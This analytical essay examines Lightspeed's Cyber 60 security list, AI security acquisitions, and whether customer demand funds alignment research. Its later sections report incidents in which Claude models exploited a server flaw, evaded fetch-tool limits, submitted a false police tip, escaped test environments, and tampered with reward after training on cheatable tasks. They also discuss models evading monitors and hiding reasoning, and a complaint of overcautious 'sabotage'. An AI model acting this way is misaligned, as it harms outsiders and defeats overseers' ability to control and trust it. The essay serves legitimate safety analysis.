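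Lightspeed's announcement describes the outcome as "Rigorous Selection, Objective Results". To its credit, Lightspeed marks its own investments in the full report. They make up 23 of the 60 companies (38%), with six in the early-stage group, eight in early growth and nine in growth. The shorter announcement has no such marks, although four of the five companies it names under supply chain security are Lightspeed investments.

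A high share of Lightspeed holdings on the list doesn't prove bias, because a good investor should own stakes in many successful companies, and companies it has backed are more likely to answer its requests for data. Lightspeed's holdings are also only six of the 21 companies the announcement sorts into five market areas, a smaller share than on the whole list. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know which start-ups with similar revenue and growth were left off, and Lightspeed does not publish that.

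Partners' judgement probably matters most in the early-stage group, where revenue is small. The 2024 list included Straiker, which Lightspeed had backed that year, with a note that the company "has not yet publicly released its solution". The 2025 list included another Lightspeed investment, Litt, founded that year. Litt's chief executive, Yossi Torati, was running A Security when it launched publicly in June 2026, so A Security is almost certainly Litt under a new name. Vega, which Lightspeed had not backed, also made the 2025 list while still operating in secret. Companies can have paying customers before they launch publicly, but a place on the list is weak evidence of demand for a product that customers can't yet openly buy.

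The list is also a poor measure of the size of AI security. By the report's descriptions, only four of the 60 companies mainly protect AI systems: Straiker, Virtue AI, WitnessAI and Zenity. Astrix could count as a fifth, since it secures AI agents along with other non-human identities. Besides XBOW, the supply chain group includes Endor Labs and Chainguard, which mainly secure open-source code.

The fourth edition has more of these companies, including Noma Security and Neo. Noma, which protects AI applications and agents, has raised $132 million, and Neo, which sells controls for software that acts on its own, announced $100 million in funding in July 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *29 из 60 компаний, вошедших в список Fortune Cyber, основаны израильтянами* (2026). Investors outside Lightspeed expect a market too. Fortune's early-stage group also includes at least four companies that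 Lightspeed has backed: Straiker, P0 Security, A Security and Cylake.

### What became of the start-ups

The first two lists included five start-ups that mainly protected AI systems. By the end of 2025, larger vendors had agreed to buy three of them. HiddenLayer, which is not in the table below, dropped off the list in 2025.

| Start-up | Cyber 60 lists | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | 2023 | Cisco announced the purchase in August 2024 |
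| Protect AI | 2023, 2024 | Palo Alto Networks announced the purchase in April 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | 2024 | F5 announced the purchase in September 2025 |
| Koi | 2025 | Palo Alto Networks bought it in February 2026 |
| Virtue AI | 2025 | Meta hired three of its four founders in June 2026 |
| Straiker | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Still independent in October 2026 |

Koi was sold less than four months after the third list came out, for $400 million according to Stiennon's *Announcing the 2026 Cyber 150*. Koi checks browser extensions and software packages as well as AI models, so only part of that price reflects AI security. Still, these sales are good evidence that established vendors consider AI security important. They also mean that customers who wanted a specialist often ended up with a large vendor anyway.

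Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* reported in 2025 that Virtue AI's chief executive, Bo Li, planned to expand from 20 staff to about 50 within the year. It also reported that the company's customers included Uber and several leading AI developers. Another customer, Glean, was also a Lightspeed investment, which makes it weaker evidence of demand. Li wanted Virtue AI to provide the security layer so that its customers could "just focus on the products".

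In June 2026 Meta hired Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and other members of the Virtue AI team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. They joined Meta Superintelligence Labs to work on the safety and reliability of Meta's products and agents. Meta did not buy the company or disclose the terms, so it is unclear what Virtue AI's investors received, if anything.

This is a bad sign for an independent market in one respect. The largest AI developers have the most to protect and the most money to spend, and Meta evidently thought the work too important to leave to a supplier. If other developers do the same, they will compete with suppliers for talent more than they buy from them. A bank or hospital can't recruit such a team, so it will still need a supplier. But it may hesitate to rely on a small one whose founders could leave, particularly for guardrails, which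 need constant updating as attackers adapt.

### A Security and Cylake

Lightspeed's two largest statements on security in 2026 concern companies that do not mainly protect AI. The first, *Outgunning AI Weaponization* (2026), announced its investment in A Security on 8 June. The company applies AI to security. Its agents attack a customer's applications, accounts and machines, look for weaknesses that an intruder could combine to get in, and guide the customer in closing that route. Lightspeed argues that attackers now use powerful models to find and exploit weaknesses within minutes, so an occasional test by human experts goes out of date almost at once. The announcement cites enthusiastic early customers in finance, health care and critical infrastructure as proof of demand, but it doesn't name them or give any sales figures.

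Three months later, Lightspeed announced in *Our Investment in Cylake* (2026) that it was leading a $245 million financing. Cylake's founder, Nir Zuk, also founded Palo Alto Networks. Cylake installs its own machines in a customer's data centre, gathers all the security data there and runs each security function as an application on that shared store. It is aimed at banks, governments and others that are not allowed to send their data to the cloud. Machine learning flags unusual events, and language models investigate them and build a fix.

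The Cylake essay argues against buying many separate products, saying that a large enterprise often has well over thirty security vendors, each with its own dashboard and bill. That number is hard to reconcile with Lightspeed's 2024 survey, in which CISOs reported an average of seven cybersecurity products. If Cylake succeeds, a prompt filter or a monitor for AI agents could become one more application for its customers to switch on, which is the outcome that would hurt a company like Straiker most.

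Lightspeed's emphasis has shifted more than its strategy. Its first Cyber 60 report already promoted AI for security, and the firm had backed consolidated platforms such as Cato Networks for years. If A Security is Litt, Lightspeed had also chosen that company by October 2025. The Cylake round is ten times what Straiker had raised by that date, but this is weak evidence of a change of mind, because several investors usually share a round and building hardware costs more than writing software. Other investors have made a similar shift. In November 2026 The Information reported that they were "paying up for startups that promise to keep defenders ahead" of AI-assisted hackers. The two deals do show that Lightspeed isn't relying on separate AI security companies to win.

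### Acquisitions as evidence of demand

Lightspeed has a good reply to much of this. Cisco, F5 and Palo Alto Networks know what their customers ask for, and they bought AI security companies when they could have waited. Those acquisitions are better evidence of demand than survey answers. Such sales can also pay investors well. Koi sold for more than eight times the $48 million it had raised. A founder could reasonably build a company with such a sale in mind.

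The reply is a strong defence of investing in AI security but a weaker defence of Chahal's prediction of a new category of platforms on the scale of Wiz. Google paid 80 times as much for Wiz as Palo Alto Networks paid for Koi. An investor with a fifth of each company would have received $6.4 billion from the Wiz sale and $80 million from the Koi sale, a small sum for a firm that manages $28.2 billion. Large vendors also sometimes buy a start-up before it has many paying customers because they fear that a rival will buy it first.

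Lightspeed could provide better evidence than it has. It collects revenue and growth figures from hundreds of start-ups for each list, and it could publish totals for each kind of product without identifying any company. Those totals would show how much customers spend on products that secure AI, and whether sales of those products are growing faster than sales of security products that use AI.

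## How does the commercial case relate to alignment and safety research?

Most of the AI security start-ups on the Cyber 60 sell protection that a customer adds to someone else's model. Lightspeed also argues that safety built into the model itself makes money, and it has a large financial stake in that claim. In 2025 it led Anthropic's $3.5 billion Series E as the largest investor in the round. By the time it published *Deepening Our Partnership With Anthropic* later that year, it had invested in the company three times in a row.

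The claim matters for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, whether or not anyone attacks it. If customers reward developers for alignment work, their spending will fund much of the research, but any work they don't reward will need other funding.

### The argument that safety speeds sales

Lightspeed made its fullest case on 27 October 2025, in Lightspeed's *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows:

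1. Large companies and governments use AI for important work only if they trust it.
2. A developer earns that trust by building safety into its systems from the start.
3. A developer that invests early in safety therefore wins large contracts sooner.

The historical example is Rubrik, a data protection company in Lightspeed's portfolio. On 7 May 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. Colonial shut down the pipeline to keep the infection away from the systems that operate it, and paid a $4.4 million ransom. Petrol stations across the southeast ran out of fuel. According to Lightspeed, Rubrik had by then built encryption and protected copies into its core product, so its customers could recover from such attacks in minutes. Rivals that had treated security as an afterthought never caught up, and Rubrik's revenue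 passed $1 billion.

The story supports the first premise better than the second. A company can test a backup product by wiping a spare machine and timing the recovery, but a bank that buys access to Claude can't similarly test how the model will behave in a situation nobody has tried. The bank has to rely on its own experience and the developer's reputation, which can be good because of marketing as well as safety work.

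In the Rubrik story, demand also follows a disaster. In its Series F essay on Anthropic, Lightspeed similarly predicts a "WannaCry moment" in AI, named after the 2017 ransomware attack, after which the world will demand the safety work Anthropic has been doing all along. By October the firm was arguing that the market was already choosing trust, although it conceded that no acute AI disaster had happened yet. The difference matters to developers because, if customers will pay only after a disaster, a careful developer has to fund safety work itself until then, while its rivals spend the same money on more capable models.

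The October essay lists four things that large companies need before they can use AI widely, and names investments that meet most of them.

| Need | What the customer wants | Investment named |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and auditability | To explain an AI system's decision to a regulator | Anthropic, Goodfire |
| Monitoring and misuse prevention | To find weaknesses and detect abuse | Anthropic, Virtue AI |
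| Steerability | To keep reliable control of increasingly autonomous systems | None |
| Defence against AI-enabled threats | To withstand attackers who use AI | Cyera |

Of the needs Lightspeed lists, steerability is the closest to alignment and the only one for which it names no company. Lightspeed calls steerability "still an emerging science", which may explain why. The last need on the list has little to do with making models safe.

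Goodfire works on mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Lightspeed led the company's $7 million seed round and gave its reasons in *Goodfire* (2024). An engineer can fix a fault in ordinary software by changing a line of code, but a language model has billions of interacting parameters, so there is no single line to change. The engineer can retrain the model, which is expensive and may change its behaviour elsewhere, or reword the prompt by trial and error. Goodfire proposed instead to find the pattern inside the model that corresponds to a concept, label it and edit it directly.

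The 2024 essay mentions safety but mainly presents Goodfire as a debugging tool for engineers. Alignment researchers want the same tool because, if they could read a model's concepts reliably, they might detect that it was deceiving its testers even when its answers looked fine.

### What Anthropic's sales can show

Lightspeed cites Anthropic's growth as evidence that safety attracts customers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached $500 million in run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) within three months of its preview. In October, Lightspeed said this was because companies "trust it won't corrupt their codebases". Lightspeed's Series F essay gives the same figure but credits "core model intelligence" instead, and calls Anthropic's rise from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in run-rate revenue "a direct result of scaling intelligence".

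Both explanations may be partly right, but the revenue doesn't show how much each contributed. Lightspeed doesn't compare two equally capable models whose developers had different safety records, or cite a customer that turned down a better model because it trusted Claude more. One of these would be needed to tell the explanations apart.

The essay also cites Anthropic's US government contract, worth up to $200 million, which Lightspeed says would have been impossible without Claude's "ironclad reliability guarantees". But when the Defense Department announced that contract in July 2025, it also gave contracts with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the four developers take quite different approaches to safety.

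The relationship then broke down over safety. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic went to court. The essay's argument could still hold, because it concerns how reliable a model is, and the dispute was over what a developer permits. But a safety-minded developer works on reliability and also restricts how its models are used, and here the restrictions put a very large customer at risk.

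### When safety work slowed Anthropic down

Lightspeed describes safety and speed as "mutually reinforcing", but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) defines pacing as putting safety ahead of speed "when the two are in tension". Anthropic had recently moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped work on most new features.

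Anthropic made a more public sacrifice, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

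A defender of Lightspeed's essay could reasonably reply that it is about how quickly cautious customers adopt a finished model, so a developer that lost six weeks in training could make up more than that if banks and hospitals approved the model sooner. A stolen model, or one that did serious damage, could also cost far more in sales than a short delay. Investors seem to have been untroubled. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

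One morning's share price is weak evidence, though, because it reflects investors' guesses about customers, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been spreading all weekend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. Anthropic could therefore afford to wait, while a smaller developer might not survive long enough to benefit.

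Amodei says that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He has reason to stress that sacrifice, just as Lightspeed has reason to stress the profit, so his policy proposals are better evidence that caution can hurt a developer commercially. He wants laws that require outside testing and block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. A developer that expected caution to win it customers would have less need for a law making its rivals cautious too. Amodei believes that "market-like forces" can spread good practice, but his main example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with customers.

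Some precautions make the product worse for certain buyers. In November 2026 a developer, Pietro Schirano, complained that Claude sabotaged machine learning research and said he now sent such work to rival models. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reported Anthropic's response that it does not degrade such replies when people use the model but had limited some AI research skills during training. One complaint doesn't show a sales trend, but Lightspeed's essay does not account for safety measures of this kind.

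The commercial case for delaying AI development to make it safer depends mostly on how long the delay is. Better sales might cover the cost of a six-week delay. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If that is right, no plausible gain in customer trust would cover the cost of the slowdown.

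### Where security and alignment part

AI security and alignment research share many tools. A security red team tries to talk a model into misbehaving, while an alignment researcher may instead give the model an ordinary task that it could cheat on and see what it does without encouragement.

Monitoring can also help with both security and alignment, within limits. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company then built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A business could use much the same design against an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

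A firewall company can usually improve its filter safely using every attack it catches, but an alignment researcher who trains a model against every deception a detector finds may ruin the detector. Training changes a model in whatever way earns it more reward, so a model that loses reward each time a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of dropping the behaviour. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training for this reason. It also tries to avoid training on the model's written reasoning, because that could teach the model to hide what it is doing, but it found that a fraction of its runs had done so by accident.

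The fields differ most over what counts as an explanation, as a later set of incidents illustrates. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour, each of which ordinary security measures could have stopped or limited. Some cases involved the websites of American government agencies.

| What Claude did | A control that could have helped |
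|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | A repair by the server's owner, or a block on Claude's outgoing connections |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | A rule that holds every form until a person approves it |
| Got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | Tokens that expire quickly and work for only one user |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | A check on the address where the link finally leads |

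In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the website contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system treated the tip as spam. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them, according to Anderson (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

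An approval rule would have prevented both submissions. The principle of least privilege also supports blocking them, since a model that only needs to read pages shouldn't be able to post to them. A guardrail designed to detect an attacker's instructions would have helped less, because the problem began with Anthropic's own request.

The approval rule would not explain why Claude invented a sighting. Claude may have treated the page as an exercise, failed to consider that a false tip could mislead detectives, or recognized the danger and continued. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem, but knowingly continuing would be a reason to worry about the model anywhere it has access, including places where nobody thought to add a control. Anthropic had made the general point in August, writing that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first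 place".

Anthropic's inquiry into the more serious cybersecurity incidents shows one way researchers look for causes. They edited the record of one incident to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, then let the model continue. It still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This is evidence against the idea that the model was merely confused about whether it was in a simulation.

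Anthropic also tested a possible cause in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing practice tasks, and a model can pass some of those tasks by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model showed a tendency to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the public models tested behaved as badly. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the false police tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe. It also suggests repairing the practice tasks, a remedy that access controls can't provide. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its own practice tasks when it checked them that spring.

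Controls are still worth having while that research goes on. After the October review, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, as *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) also reported.

### Which safety work customers will pay for

Suppose a safety measure costs *c* and reduces the customer's expected losses by *b* and everyone else's by *e*. A self-interested customer buys the measure if *b* is greater than *c*, but society benefits whenever *b* + *e* is greater than *c*. If a check on web forms costs a company $10,000 a year, saves it $2,000 and saves outsiders $50,000, the company will leave it out, even though the check would save $52,000 in total.

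The false police tip fits this pattern, because the harm from a false lead falls on detectives and a victim's family. Lightspeed's own example, the Colonial pipeline shutdown, fits it too. Colonial paid the ransom and lost business during the shutdown, but Lightspeed puts the total damage in the billions, and drivers and other companies must have suffered much of it. Colonial had no commercial reason to spend money to prevent their losses.

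The extreme case of misalignment is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Lightspeed says that research has made this kind of misalignment "no longer just theoretical". Loss of control would harm every customer, but one company's choice of supplier barely changes the risk, so each has reason to leave the expense to others. The buyers in the essay's examples worry instead about harm to their own companies. A head of engineering fears a corrupted codebase, and a finance chief fears false accounts.

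Governments can narrow the gap by making companies pay for harm to outsiders, which turns part of *e* into *b*. Lightspeed partly acknowledges this. In its October essay, it calls for a uniform set of basic safety principles, whether voluntary or set by law, and in 2024 it expected regulation to create demand for Goodfire's explanations of model behaviour. The forecast therefore depends partly on politics as well as customer demand.

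Goodfire is also the best reason to think that private money can support more safety research than this argument suggests. A tool built for one purpose may serve another, and it is hard to confine basic research to customers' problems. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million financing that valued the company at $1.25 billion, with Lightspeed among the investors. The company reports that it used interpretability during training to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), an improvement many customers would gladly pay for. In June 2026 it also published work on detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. Few ordinary customers would ask for that, but alignment researchers need it badly, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

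The $150 million came from investors, however, so it shows what they hope customers will buy. Goodfire's other main line of business is scientific discovery. Goodfire and the company Prima Mente found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying the internal workings of a biological AI model. If hospitals and drug companies become Goodfire's best customers, the same methods could earn a good return while alignment remains a minor part of the business.

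Alignment work may find better customers among AI developers. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access to the company. A developer has better reasons than a bank to pay for research into loss of control, since it knows the models best and would take much of the blame. But it also has more reason to want embarrassing results kept quiet.
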